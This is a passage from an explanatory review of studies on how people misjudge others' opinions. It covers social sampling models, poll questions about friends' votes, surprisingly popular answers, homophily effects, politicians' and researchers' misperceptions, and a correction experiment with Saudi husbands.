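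Contact may matter little in these studies because nearly everyone has enough of it to know the standard arguments. Americans constantly hear which party favours abortion rights and which wants less immigration. *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* reports imitation tests on religion in several European countries, where exposure varied more. The researchers expected non-Christians to pass as Christians more easily in strongly Christian countries, where religious practice is more visible. Their data fitted this expectation, with some anomalies, and they say they replicated the results about a year later.

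People who passed the British test thought somewhat better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed by the absolute criterion disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. By the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%. The large difference is probably an artefact, since vegans seldom passed the absolute criterion and may also be more likely to see the other side as immoral.

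*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) came closer to Caplan's live format. It recruited 203 students at an American university, of whom 153 debated by anonymous chat for 25 minutes and 50 wrote essays. Each debate paired two students who held the same opinion, but one had to argue the opposite. Other students judged who was pretending and who had the better argument, and most of the bonus went to those who won on both counts. Some students used language models to prepare, which points to a growing weakness of the method, since writers can now get a convincing case from a chatbot without understanding it.

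Students who argued the other side, whether in a debate or an essay, felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them right afterwards. About two weeks later, only the debaters still did. The comparison between debates and essays is weak, because only 13 of the students who had written essays for the other side answered the follow-up, and the essay sessions were held in a later term, shortly after the 2024 presidential election. Students whom the judges took for genuine did not change their feelings more than those who seemed to be pretending. Gamba and colleagues suggest that preparing and thinking through the other side's case matters, rather than how convincingly students present it.

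## Estimates of friends' views, social networks and election forecasts

People may know their opponents' reasons without knowing how many opponents share them. They usually know more about friends, relatives and colleagues, whose opinions they hear directly. Some researchers argue that people estimate a population's views by thinking of the people they know, and that most of their errors arise when they generalise from this circle.

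### How well people know their circle

Evidence for this view comes from a national sample of Dutch adults, analysed in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2018). Participants estimated how ten characteristics, including income, education and health problems, were distributed among all Dutch adults and among their own social contacts, defined as adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. If people describe their contacts correctly, the average of these descriptions should roughly match the national figures. That average was typically about 5 percentage points from the true figures, while the average estimate for the whole country was about 9 points off.

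This result rules out a large shared bias, but individuals may still misjudge their circles, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The characteristics were also mostly facts about people's lives, which friends may share more openly than an unpopular opinion. In a second study, 152 people described their contacts twice, a week apart, and their two reports of how those contacts would vote correlated at .91. People's impressions of their friends' politics are therefore stable, but they can still be wrong.

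Participants whose social circles were more like the country also judged the country more accurately (a correlation of .30), as they would if they used their friends as a sample.

### The social sampling model

Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp describe the process in four steps. Suppose a country has a red party and a blue party, and a red voter estimates what share of the population votes red.

1. She recalls people she knows. Because of homophily, her circle contains more red voters than the country does.
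2. She realises that her circle isn't typical, so she sets aside the people most like herself. In this example she drops a tenth of the circle, all of them red voters.
3. She brings to mind the red voters among the rest. Her memory is imperfect, and she misses one in ten.
4. She compares the red voters she has recalled with everyone she kept in step 2, and turns the result into a percentage.

She need not do this consciously. The result depends on how strong homophily is, as measured in the model by the Coleman index. The index is 0 when circles have the same mix of voters as the population and 1 when they contain only like-minded people. If 60% of the country votes red and the index is 0.3, the red share of a red voter's circle is 30% of the way from 60% to 100%, or 72%. A blue voter's circle is 42% red.

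| Coleman index | Voter | Red share of circle | Red share after step 2 | Estimate for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Red | 72% | 69% | 62% |
| 0.3 | Blue | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.08 | Red | 63% | 59% | 53% |
| 0.08 | Blue | 56% | 62% | 56% |

Red voters' guesses of the red share are 20 points higher than blue voters' under the stronger homophily, which is the false consensus effect, but 3 points lower under the weaker homophily. Psychologists call this reversal false uniqueness, in which people who hold a view think it is less common than people who don't hold it do. It happens because dropping like-minded friends overcorrects when the circle was already nearly representative.

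To test the prediction, the researchers asked 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten yes-or-no characteristics. The Americans showed false consensus on six and false uniqueness on four, and the Germans showed false consensus on only two. In both countries, the false consensus effect tended to be larger for characteristics with more homophily (correlations of .50 and .61), though correlations across ten items are imprecise.

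The wording of the question can also create a false consensus effect or its opposite. Suppose that half of a country smokes, that everyone's circle reflects this, and that people overlook one in ten members of the group they are asked about. They will then put that group's share at 45%, whichever group it is. If researchers ask smokers about non-smokers and non-smokers about smokers, the smokers' answer implies that 55% smoke, while the non-smokers say 45%. If they ask each group about itself, the gap is the same size but reversed. An experiment with 104 Americans found the largest false consensus effect with the first format and the smallest with the second, as the model predicts.

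The model gives a person's own view no special weight, unlike explanations based on projection. Surveys can't easily distinguish the two explanations, since people whose friends agree with them would give similar answers under either. The model probably doesn't replace projection entirely, because few of the students in the sandwich-board study can have seen their friends face such a request, and their guesses still followed their own choices.

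### Asking people how their friends will vote

If people know their circles well, pollsters can learn from them about voters who never answer polls. People may also find it easier to say that their friends support an embarrassing candidate than to admit their own support. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*. In two American polls before the 2016 presidential election, one by the research company GfK and one by the University of Southern California, respondents said how they would vote and what percentage of their social contacts would vote for each candidate.

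| | Result | GfK, own vote | GfK, friends | USC, own vote | USC, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 48.2% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Donald Trump | 46.1% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 46.3% | 49.4% |
| Others | 5.7% | 10.6% | 6.1% | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| Clinton's lead | 2.1 points | 3.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 | −3.9 |
| Average error per row of candidates | | 3.3 points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The friends question had the smaller average error in both polls, mainly because it estimated support for minor candidates more accurately. It was worse at predicting the gap between Clinton and Trump, which is the forecast most people want.

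Presidents are elected state by state, through the Electoral College, and the friends question predicted state winners better than the own-vote question did. It was right in 77% of states against 61% in the USC poll, and in 67% against 65% in the GfK poll. These polls had only 44 and 27 respondents per state, and averaging 3,073 state polls gave the right winner in 90% of states. But in the 11 closely contested states, the friends question correctly predicted 9 winners in one poll and 8 in the other, compared with 6 for the average of state polls.

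The friends question was the only question in the USC poll that gave Trump a majority in the Electoral College. It also put him almost 4 points ahead in the national vote, which he lost by 2, so the forecast of his win was correct partly because it overestimated his support.

The result was clearer in the 2017 French presidential election, where asking people about their friends' votes gave more accurate forecasts of both rounds than asking about their own. In a poll of 1,003 people before the first round, the average error was 1.2 points for the question about friends and 1.6 for the question about their own vote. For the run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, the errors were 1.9 and 4.2 points.

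Friends' votes may also help to predict changes of mind. Among 1,263 Americans who answered the USC poll repeatedly, those whose friends leaned toward another candidate were less likely to vote as they had said they would. This effect was small compared with that of their own stated intention. The reports about friends may be somewhat unreliable, because Trump voters' own intentions predicted what they later said about their friends. These voters may have persuaded their friends or dropped some who disagreed, but they may also have projected their own choice onto them.

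### Asking people who will win

Pollsters can ask people who they think will win as well as who they intend to vote for. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the two questions using the American National Election Studies, which asked the same people both questions about a month before presidential elections. From 1952 to 2008, most respondents correctly predicted the winner in 12 of 15 elections, and most intended to vote for the winner in 11.

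The surveys also asked who would carry the respondent's state, which gives 345 races. The candidate whom most people expected to win did so in 279 races (81%), and the candidate whom most people intended to vote for won in 239 (69%). In the 76 races where these were different candidates, the one whom most people expected to win did so about three times in four.

If two-thirds of people expect a candidate to win, the candidate won't usually get two-thirds of the vote, so the answers need converting. Rothschild and Wolfers assume that everyone has a noisy impression of a candidate's vote share, correct on average, and expects a win if the impression is above 50%. They estimate that these impressions have a standard deviation of 15 points. The forecast is then

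vote share = 50% + 15 points × *z*,

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has the given share of people below it. For two-thirds, *z* is 0.43 and the forecast is about 56%. Across 311 state races, forecasts of this kind missed the vote share by 6.7 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the raw own-vote figures.

An impression with a standard deviation of 15 points is only about as precise as a random sample of 11 voters. Rothschild and Wolfers describe people as answering as if they had polled twenty of their friends. The average state sample had only 38 respondents, but asking them who would win in effect drew on a much larger sample.

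Rothschild and Wolfers found that asking people who they expect to win, rather than how they will vote, helped most in small samples. Polls with a thousand respondents have far less sampling error to remove. Asking who will win also worked better when people had politically mixed acquaintances and did not rely too heavily on the same information, since a pollster learns little more from a thousand people repeating one news story than from the story itself.

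Still, the winner question also did well against larger polls. Andreas Graefe reported on an LSE blog (2014) that in the last 100 days before each US presidential election from 1988 to 2012, it forecast vote shares more accurately than own-vote polls, prediction markets, experts and statistical models. Its average error was less than half that of the own-vote polls.

Psychologists had described people's tendency to expect their own candidate to win as wishful thinking. Rothschild and Wolfers explain it as a rational inference, extending Dawes's defence of projection from a voter's own choice to the choices of friends.

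### Failures and successes since 2016

Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, extended the friends question to the 2017 Dutch and 2018 Swedish elections.

In the 2020 US election, the friends question again performed better nationally than ordinary polls, which did badly, according to USC Dornsife's *Can these questions continue to make political polls more accurate?* But before the vote, USC Dornsife's *Are these experimental polling questions pointing to a Trump victory?* reported that the question's state figures implied Joe Biden would lose the Electoral College, which he won. Soon after the election, Galesic explained that the poll had too few participants in each state for good forecasts.

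A larger failure came in the 2022 congressional elections. The radio programme Planet Money had the Marist College poll include questions on who would win and how people's friends, family and colleagues would vote. When people were asked about their own vote, the parties were roughly level, which was close to the result. Republicans led by 10 to 14 points on the winner question and by 12 to 16 on the friends question. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How did NPR's poll get things so so so wrong* (2022), suggests that Republicans may have been more open about their politics or had larger circles, so more people could name a Republican they knew. News reports were also predicting a Republican win, which would have affected answers to the winner question.

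The question's wording may have contributed. The successful polls asked what percentage of friends would vote for each candidate, while Planet Money, as far as its report shows, asked whom they would vote for as a group. Suppose three-quarters of people have circles that are 55% Republican and the rest have circles that are 35% Republican. The average circle is evenly split, but three-quarters of people will say that their friends are voting Republican. The same problem may explain the results of two Fox News surveys from 2020, which a reader cites in a comment on Gelman's post *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024). More people thought their neighbours supported Trump than Biden, by 5 points in August and 11 in October, while Biden led by about 10 when respondents were asked about their own vote.

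In 2024 a French bettor won a fortune on Trump after studying polls that asked about neighbours, including some he had commissioned and kept private. Gelman points out that outsiders can't check the private polls, and thinks the bettor was lucky as well as shrewd. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where Galesic now works, has better evidence. Its *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) reports that asking people how their friends would vote gave more accurate forecasts than asking how they would vote themselves in eight elections, including the American and Austrian ones of 2024. In Austria, a survey of 990 people had an average error of 1.9 points with the friends question and 3 points with the own-vote question. Asking what percentage of all voters would choose each candidate was slightly more accurate still in both countries in 2024, but not in earlier American elections.

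Galesic says that such questions always gave better predictions than the own-vote question in the same survey. That is true of her team's average errors, but not of the estimates of Clinton's lead in 2016. The results for the eight elections also come from the team that developed the friends question, and its state figures implied the wrong winner in 2020. The Fox News surveys and the 2022 poll came from other pollsters, who worded the question differently.

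Forecasts based on who people thought would win also disagreed in 2024. Leiter and Lewis-Beck reported in October that more Americans expected Trump to win than Kamala Harris in four polls, and he did. A map of state-by-state expectations in NPR Illinois' *Your 'Citizen Forecast' calls the presidential race for* (2024) showed Harris winning. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024), which averaged expectations with polls and other methods, also predicted that Harris would win, with 276 of the 538 electoral votes, but she received 226.

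### Surprisingly popular answers

These forecasts use people's guesses about others in place of their own answers. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used both in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, and it can find the right answer even when most people are wrong.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% say yes when it isn't. Everyone knows these two percentages and starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely. By Bayes's rule, someone who thinks the answer is yes should then put the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 58%,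 and someone who thinks it is no should put it at 22%.

| Answer | Share giving it | Their prediction of how many will say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 80% |
| No | 35% | 71% |
| Everyone | | 76% |

People predicted that 76% would say yes, but only 65% did, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The method works because each person's prediction is a weighted average of 65% and 90%. As long as anyone gives some weight to 90%, the figure for the wrong case, the average prediction must exceed the actual 65%.

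Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence.

The rule depends on informed people knowing that others are likely to be wrong. If those who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital projected their knowledge so strongly that they expected only 30% to say yes, the average prediction would fall to 62%. "Yes" would then be more popular than predicted, and the rule would wrongly select it. The rule also needs a question with a correct answer, so it can't settle which policy people should prefer.

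### Homophily and the size of a minority

The social sampling model assumes that people's social circles lean toward their own side. In *Homophily and minority-group size explain perception biases in social networks* (2019), Eun Lee, Fariba Karimi and colleagues showed that people in such networks can overestimate or underestimate a minority's size even if they report exactly what they see. The direction and size of the error depend on how strong homophily is, whether it is equal on both sides, and how large the minority is. Their predictions matched a survey in several countries and calculations on six real networks.

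Suppose that two people who agree are three times as likely to know each other as two people who disagree, and that everyone takes their acquaintances as typical. If 20% of the population holds a minority view, a minority member knows like-minded people and others in the ratio 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to 0.8. That member would therefore estimate that 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of the population shares their view.

| True size of minority | What the minority sees | What the majority sees | Average over everyone |
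|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| 40% | 67% | 18% | 38% |

The minority always overestimates its own size, and the majority always underestimates the size of the minority. The smallest minority exaggerates most in relative terms, believing it is nearly three times its true size. A minority of 40% can believe it is a clear majority. If people mostly knew those who disagreed with them, the errors would reverse.

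### Homophily and climate policy

In the example, the majority overestimates its own size. In surveys about climate policy, by contrast, both supporters and opponents underestimated the majority's size. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* tested how far networks could produce this pattern. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues simulated two kinds of network in which two-thirds of people supported a policy and each person estimated support from their own view and their contacts' views. In one kind, as in the example, only agreement affected the chance that two people were connected. In the other, people also preferred to connect to those who already had many contacts, so a few people had very many contacts.

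Americans guessed, on average, that 37% of the public supported a carbon tax, when 67% did. If supporters and opponents both had a threefold preference for friends who shared their view, supporters would see 86% support among their friends and opponents 40%. The average would be about 70%, slightly above the true figure.

Homophily alone could produce a guess that low only if the two sides behaved very differently. For example, the average estimate would be 39% if opponents were ten times as likely to know a given fellow opponent as a given supporter, while supporters were half as likely to know a given fellow supporter as a given opponent. Landgren and colleagues found errors of the observed size in only about 6% of the combinations they examined in one kind of network and 3% in the other. They consider it implausible that supporters seek out opponents.

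They then added rescaling. If people give equal weight to what they see and to a prior of 50%, the supporters and opponents in the threefold example would report 71% and 45%, and the average would fall to 62%. A prior of about 9% would lower the average to 36%, close to the survey result. But the main reason to think people have such a low prior is that they underestimate support, which is what the prior is supposed to explain. Landgren and colleagues warn against this circular argument.

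A third version of the simulation gave opponents more prominence, as if the media covered them more, by swapping the best-connected supporters with the least-connected opponents. Swapping fewer than 10% of the network's members was enough to make both sides underestimate support, opponents more than supporters, even with equal homophily. This version matches the surveys best, but evidence for the media coverage it assumes is mixed. A study of American television found overwhelmingly favourable coverage of climate policy on some channels, overwhelmingly critical coverage on Fox News, and no clear lean against climate policy overall. The simulations make it unlikely that friendships alone explain why both sides underestimate support, but the full explanation remains unknown.

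### A few prolific posters

Social media can make a minority prominent because some people post far more than others. Suppose that 90 of 100 users hold moderate views and post once a week, while 10 hold extreme views and post ten times a week. The extreme users write 100 of the 190 weekly posts. A reader who assumes that posts are representative of users would conclude that 53% of users hold extreme views, when 10% do.

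Lee, Neumann and colleagues measured a misjudgement of this kind in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025). On average, Americans thought that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments and that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news. Platform data put the true shares between 3% and 7%. Rescaling explains much of the error. With a prior of 50% and a weight of 0.25 on the truth, the earlier formula turns shares of 3% to 7% into answers of about 30% to 34%. The remaining 10 points or so are more likely to come from mistaking the volume of harmful posts for the number of people writing them, though the survey can't prove that.

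Readers can also misjudge the people who do post. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted Twitter users shortly after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they felt. Other people who read the posts consistently judged the writers to be more outraged than the writers had reported. Readers who used social media most to learn about politics overestimated more.

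In follow-up experiments, overestimating the outrage of individual writers led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole network, and to think its members more extreme and more hostile to the other side. Accuracy was again judged against the writers' own reports, and some writers may have played down their anger when a researcher asked. The experiments are firmer evidence, because the researchers controlled which posts people saw, but they measured impressions of a particular set of posts. Surveys of party supporters have found no consistent link between social media use and accuracy about the other party, so it is unclear how much these impressions affect what people believe about the country.

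## Politicians and experts estimating the views of others

Most participants in the studies so far had little to lose from misjudging other people's views, but politicians can lose their seats. Politicians also receive letters, hold public meetings and sometimes commission polls, so they have more evidence than most citizens. Scholars have an advantage in judging opinion in their own field because they read their colleagues' work and argue with them at conferences. If stakes, contact or knowledge made people good judges of opinion, these groups should do much better than everyone else.

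### How far politicians misjudge voters

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports an October 2014 survey of about 1,800 candidates for US state legislatures, 685 of whom already held office. About one in five of the candidates contacted replied. Each candidate estimated what percentage of people in the district would agree with each of several policy statements. The benchmark was a survey of 56,200 Americans who answered nearly identical questions that year. The last two columns of the table give the average error of each party's candidates, in percentage points.

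| Policy | Support in the average district | Candidates' average guess | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Abortion always a matter of choice | 55% | 46% | −6 | −15 |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% | −6 | −13 |
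| Employers may refuse to cover birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |

On all seven policies, the average candidate thought their district was more conservative than it was. Republicans made this mistake on every policy, and Democrats made it on every policy except birth control, where they thought their district was slightly more liberal than it was.

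Rescaling could explain some of this. Most people in the average district took the liberal side on six of the seven policies, so any pull toward 50% would make districts look too conservative. But that pull doesn't explain why candidates put support for three popular liberal policies below half, or why they guessed 37% for the one liberal policy that a minority supported, which was further from 50% than actual support. Rescaling better fits a question from a 2012 pilot survey. Only 9% of people in the average district wanted to abolish all federal welfare programmes, and candidates guessed 32%. With a prior of 50%, the earlier formula gives between 24% and 36%, depending on the weight.

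The candidates knew which districts were more liberal than others. Broockman and Skovron estimated opinion in each district with a statistical model that predicts each demographic group's views and weights the groups by their numbers in the census. Candidates' guesses rose steadily with these estimates but overstated how conservative the districts were. In districts evenly divided on same-sex marriage, the average Republican candidate thought opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one.

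In the few districts where both parties' candidates replied, the Republicans gave more conservative answers about the same residents. At least one candidate in such a pair must be wrong, even if the benchmark is inaccurate. The comparison doesn't show which one, but other national polls agreed with the benchmark, which suggests the Democrats were closer. Comparing the guesses only with the opinions of people who had voted changed the results little.

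Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked similar questions of the senior aides who advise members of Congress on how to vote. In August 2016, 101 aides replied, about a tenth of those contacted. Of these, 91% underestimated support for background checks in their state or district, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

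Within each party, aides' guesses had almost no relation to actual opinion in their districts. A moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected, because the survey had only about 50 aides per party and opinion on each issue varied little between districts. The aides were not necessarily less accurate than the candidates, despite their weaker results.

Politicians outside the United States also tend to overestimate how conservative voters are. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Averaged over all the policies they judged, 81% of the politicians overestimated how conservative voters were. The share ranged from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada. The main exception was immigration,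 on which Canadian and German politicians overestimated how liberal voters were. Unlike in the United States, right-wing politicians did not consistently err more than left-wing ones.

### Politicians and citizens on the same questions

The best evidence on whether politicians judge public opinion better than the people they represent comes from the same four-country interviews. The figures above can't settle this, because the American candidates and the Americans who misjudged support for climate policy estimated opinion on different subjects in different populations. *Inaccurate politicians* (Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) compares the politicians' estimates with those of 6,653 citizens, who answered identically worded questions and were scored in the same way. Each person estimated national or regional support for eight policy proposals. The comparison covers 488 politicians in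 three of the countries, because Swiss politicians judged only narrower groups.

| | Politicians | Citizens | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities placed on the wrong side, out of 8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Average absolute error | 17.6 points | 20.9 points | 28.6 to 32.0 points |

The politicians were more accurate than the citizens, but by only about three points. Some of that difference may reflect effort, since politicians answered with an interviewer in the room and citizens answered online. Politicians also made mistakes when opinion was not closely divided. In 70% of the cases where they were wrong about which side had the majority, at least 60% of citizens with an opinion were on the other side.

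Random guessing is a weak benchmark. If the true share lies a distance *d* from one half, a random guess misses it by 0.25 + *d*² on average. The random-guess errors in the table therefore imply that always answering 50% would miss by at most about 19 points on average in Wallonia and 26 in Germany, compared with 16 for Walloon politicians and 20 for German politicians. Walgrave and colleagues also count an estimate of 50% as being on the right side of any majority, so someone who always gave that answer would never be marked wrong. This measure favors cautious guessers, so the politicians' mistakes on it are stronger evidence that they misjudge public opinion.

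Politicians were no better at judging their own party's voters than at judging the general public, although they might care more about those voters and neglect general opinion as a result. Their average error for their own voters was about 20 points, two or three more than for the general public. Part of this difference may come from the benchmark, since some parties had few voters in the citizen surveys. With 40 voters, the minimum Walgrave and colleagues accepted, the benchmark has a standard error of up to 8 points. Even so, politicians who misjudged the public also tended to misjudge their own supporters, so they do not seem to specialise in one or the other.

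Electoral pressure made little difference to how accurately politicians and their aides estimated voters' views. American candidates in competitive districts were only slightly more accurate than others, and congressional aides whose bosses faced close races were generally no more accurate than other aides. Republican aides who expected their bosses to win by two points were still off by about 43 points when estimating support for background checks. Long-serving aides were no more accurate than new ones. Incumbents were slightly more accurate than challengers, but this may be because people who judge voters' views well are more likely to win.

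### Who contacts politicians

Politicians might misjudge their constituents' views because the people they hear from differ from the people they represent. In a 2008 survey, 36% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats said they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. Republicans were especially likely to contact Republican members, making up 50% of residents in those members' districts but 62% of the people who got in touch. In districts with Democratic members, Republicans made up 36% of residents and 40% of the people who got in touch.

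This fits the direction of the errors, since both parties' politicians would hear too much from Republicans, and Republican politicians most of all. But the effect is too small to explain the size of the errors. Suppose every Democrat in a Republican member's district favoured a policy and no Republican did. A member who assumed that the people who got in touch were typical would guess 38% support instead of the true 50%, an error of 12 points. Real parties are never so far apart, yet Republican candidates were off by 13 to 42 points.

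Contact could have more influence if the people who get in touch hold stronger views than the rest of their party. Gun policy is the clearest case. In Pew Research Center surveys, 46% of gun owners in the National Rifle Association had contacted an official about it, compared with 12% of people without guns. Candidates also made their largest error on background checks. Broockman and Skovron treat contact as one sign of a wider imbalance that includes town hall meetings and organised campaigns. They add that Republicans were not clearly more likely to make contact in surveys from 1980 to 1992, and that older studies of politicians' perceptions don't show the same conservative lean, though those studies had serious limitations.

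The explanation that conservatives contact politicians more often does not hold up well in other countries. Pilet and colleagues asked citizens in four countries where they stood on each policy and whether they had contacted a politician in the past year. Citizens with conservative views on pensions were more likely to have done so, but the same was not consistently true for other issues. Politicians' estimates of public opinion still leaned conservative on most issues, so something else must be influencing them, such as business lobbying or a few memorable campaigners.

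Interest groups may contribute to congressional aides' errors about what constituents think. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups made larger errors. The business groups in the study mostly took conservative positions, so the study can't separate the influence of business from the influence of ideology. In an experiment, the researchers asked aides to imagine receiving letters from constituents about a bill, and varied who had sent them. Aides were more likely to see letters as representative of their constituents when they came from a business's employees than when they came from ordinary residents. Aides' errors may therefore come partly from how they weigh the letters they receive, and not only from which letters arrive.

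Another experiment tested whether campaign donations change aides' own opinions. Aides saw a list of groups and reported only how many had given them a new perspective on a policy. For half the aides, the list also included groups that had donated to their boss. These aides counted 0.45 more items on average, which implies that 45% had changed their view after talking to a donor. The margin of error runs from below zero to almost 100%, so the experiment provides little information about how common this is. It also did not test what aides thought their constituents wanted.

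### Politicians' own views

Projection could affect politicians as it does everyone else. Among the congressional aides, those who favoured a policy gave higher estimates of support, relative to the truth, than those who opposed it. The difference ranged from 17 points on infrastructure to 36 on gun checks. Under a uniform prior, two people with opposite opinions and no other evidence could justify estimates 33 points apart. Aides' offices generally log every call, email and letter, so aides have far more evidence than that, and their estimates should have been much closer together. However, an aide who favours gun control may work for a member who hears mostly from its supporters, which would produce a gap without projection.

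Politicians in the four-country interviews also projected their own views, more strongly onto their party's voters than onto the general public. In at least three of the four countries, they were no better than ordinary citizens at avoiding mistaken projection. When researchers in a separate experiment encouraged elected officials not to project their views, the officials overestimated support for their favoured policies less but were no better at identifying which side had the majority.

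Unelected elites show the same tendency. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, studied such elites in the United States, including lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. According to Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, those who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. Furnas said in a Niskanen Center interview that the effect was no stronger among elites who put more trust in partisan news sources. The interviewer, Matt Grossmann, observed that the results gave less support to the idea of a general conservative lean in elites' estimates.

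Projection alone can't explain that lean among politicians, because Democratic candidates also underestimated their districts' support for gun control, which their party generally favours. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, show how projection and a general lean can combine. They asked 788 municipal politicians in Canada to place their average resident on a left-right scale, and to show the spread of residents with 20 tokens, as party supporters did in the earlier experiments. Compared with how residents placed themselves, the politicians' estimates were too conservative, by 0.67 points in the single answers and by 0.19 with the tokens. For comparison, Canadian men and women differ by about 0.5 points.

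Politicians tended to place their first tokens near their own position, then added too many conservatives. These two errors largely cancelled out for left-wing politicians but added up for right-wing ones. The tokens seem to have helped partly by making politicians think longer. Those who placed them first gave better single answers afterwards, and this gain accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The researchers did not give the task to ordinary residents, so the result doesn't show that politicians' knowledge compares better with other people's than the surveys suggest.

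Canadian politicians placed residents too far to the right even compared with how residents described themselves. This counts against another defence of politicians, which is that people can favour liberal policies one by one and still think of themselves as conservative, so a politician who pays attention to how voters describe themselves might seem wrong about their policy views.

### Philosophers and AI researchers judging their colleagues

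Scholars estimating their colleagues' views are judging a much smaller group than a politician's district, and its members publish their opinions. In 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers on 30 central questions, such as whether God exists and whether free will is compatible with determinism. They also asked philosophers to predict how their colleagues would answer. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers conclude that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about how opinion is divided in their own profession.

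Specialisation may partly explain why philosophers mispredicted their colleagues' views. A philosopher of physics can know the debate about the nature of time well and still have little idea what most colleagues think about ethics. The survey is also an imperfect benchmark, because slightly fewer than half of the 1,972 philosophers in the main target group took part. If those with firm opinions were more willing to answer, some of the predictions were more accurate than they appear.

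*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues, reports a survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. In May and June 2022, the researchers answered questions about disputes in their field and predicted one another's answers. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average prediction was 47%.

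Rescaling accounts for some of this error. With a prior of 50%, the formula turns 17% into an answer of 31% to 40%, which leaves 7 to 16 points unexplained. But a prior of 50% can't explain mistakes about evenly divided questions. Researchers split almost exactly in half on whether solving the field's problems requires linguistic structure, such as grammar, and on whether it requires built-in assumptions about language. They underestimated their colleagues' support for both. All of these errors made the field seem to believe in scaling more than it did. Advocates of scaling were prominent at the time, and their colleagues may have overestimated how many of them there were, as social media readers do with people who post a lot.

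These answers predate the release of ChatGPT by several months, so the 17% figure reflects opinion in 2022 and is no guide to what such researchers believe now. Rapid progress since then could have made the predictions more accurate, by giving everyone the same striking evidence, or less accurate, if opinions changed faster than people noticed. Neither survey of scholars asked outsiders the prediction questions, so the surveys show that specialists misjudged their colleagues, but not whether they predicted better than outsiders would have.

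## Experiments that tell people what others really think

Politicians and scholars misjudge other people's views even when they have strong reasons to know them, so researchers have tried telling people what others really think. In a correction experiment, researchers ask participants to guess others' views, show the real figure to a randomly chosen half, and then compare the two halves.

The results also help show how firmly people held a mistaken guess and whether it influenced them. If a single survey result moves someone's guess by 30 points, the guess was not a firm belief. If the guess changes but the person's feelings and conduct do not, the error probably had little influence on either. A correction can make estimates more accurate, warm feelings or change conduct without doing the other two.

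### Married men in Saudi Arabia

In 2017 fewer than 15% of Saudi women aged 15 or over had a job, and husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives worked. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, suspected that many husbands approved of women working outside the home but thought other men did not. They invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the 29 others in his group.

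In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers showed a random half of the men the real figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and asked what their wives had done since.

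| | Men who saw no figure | Men who saw the real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
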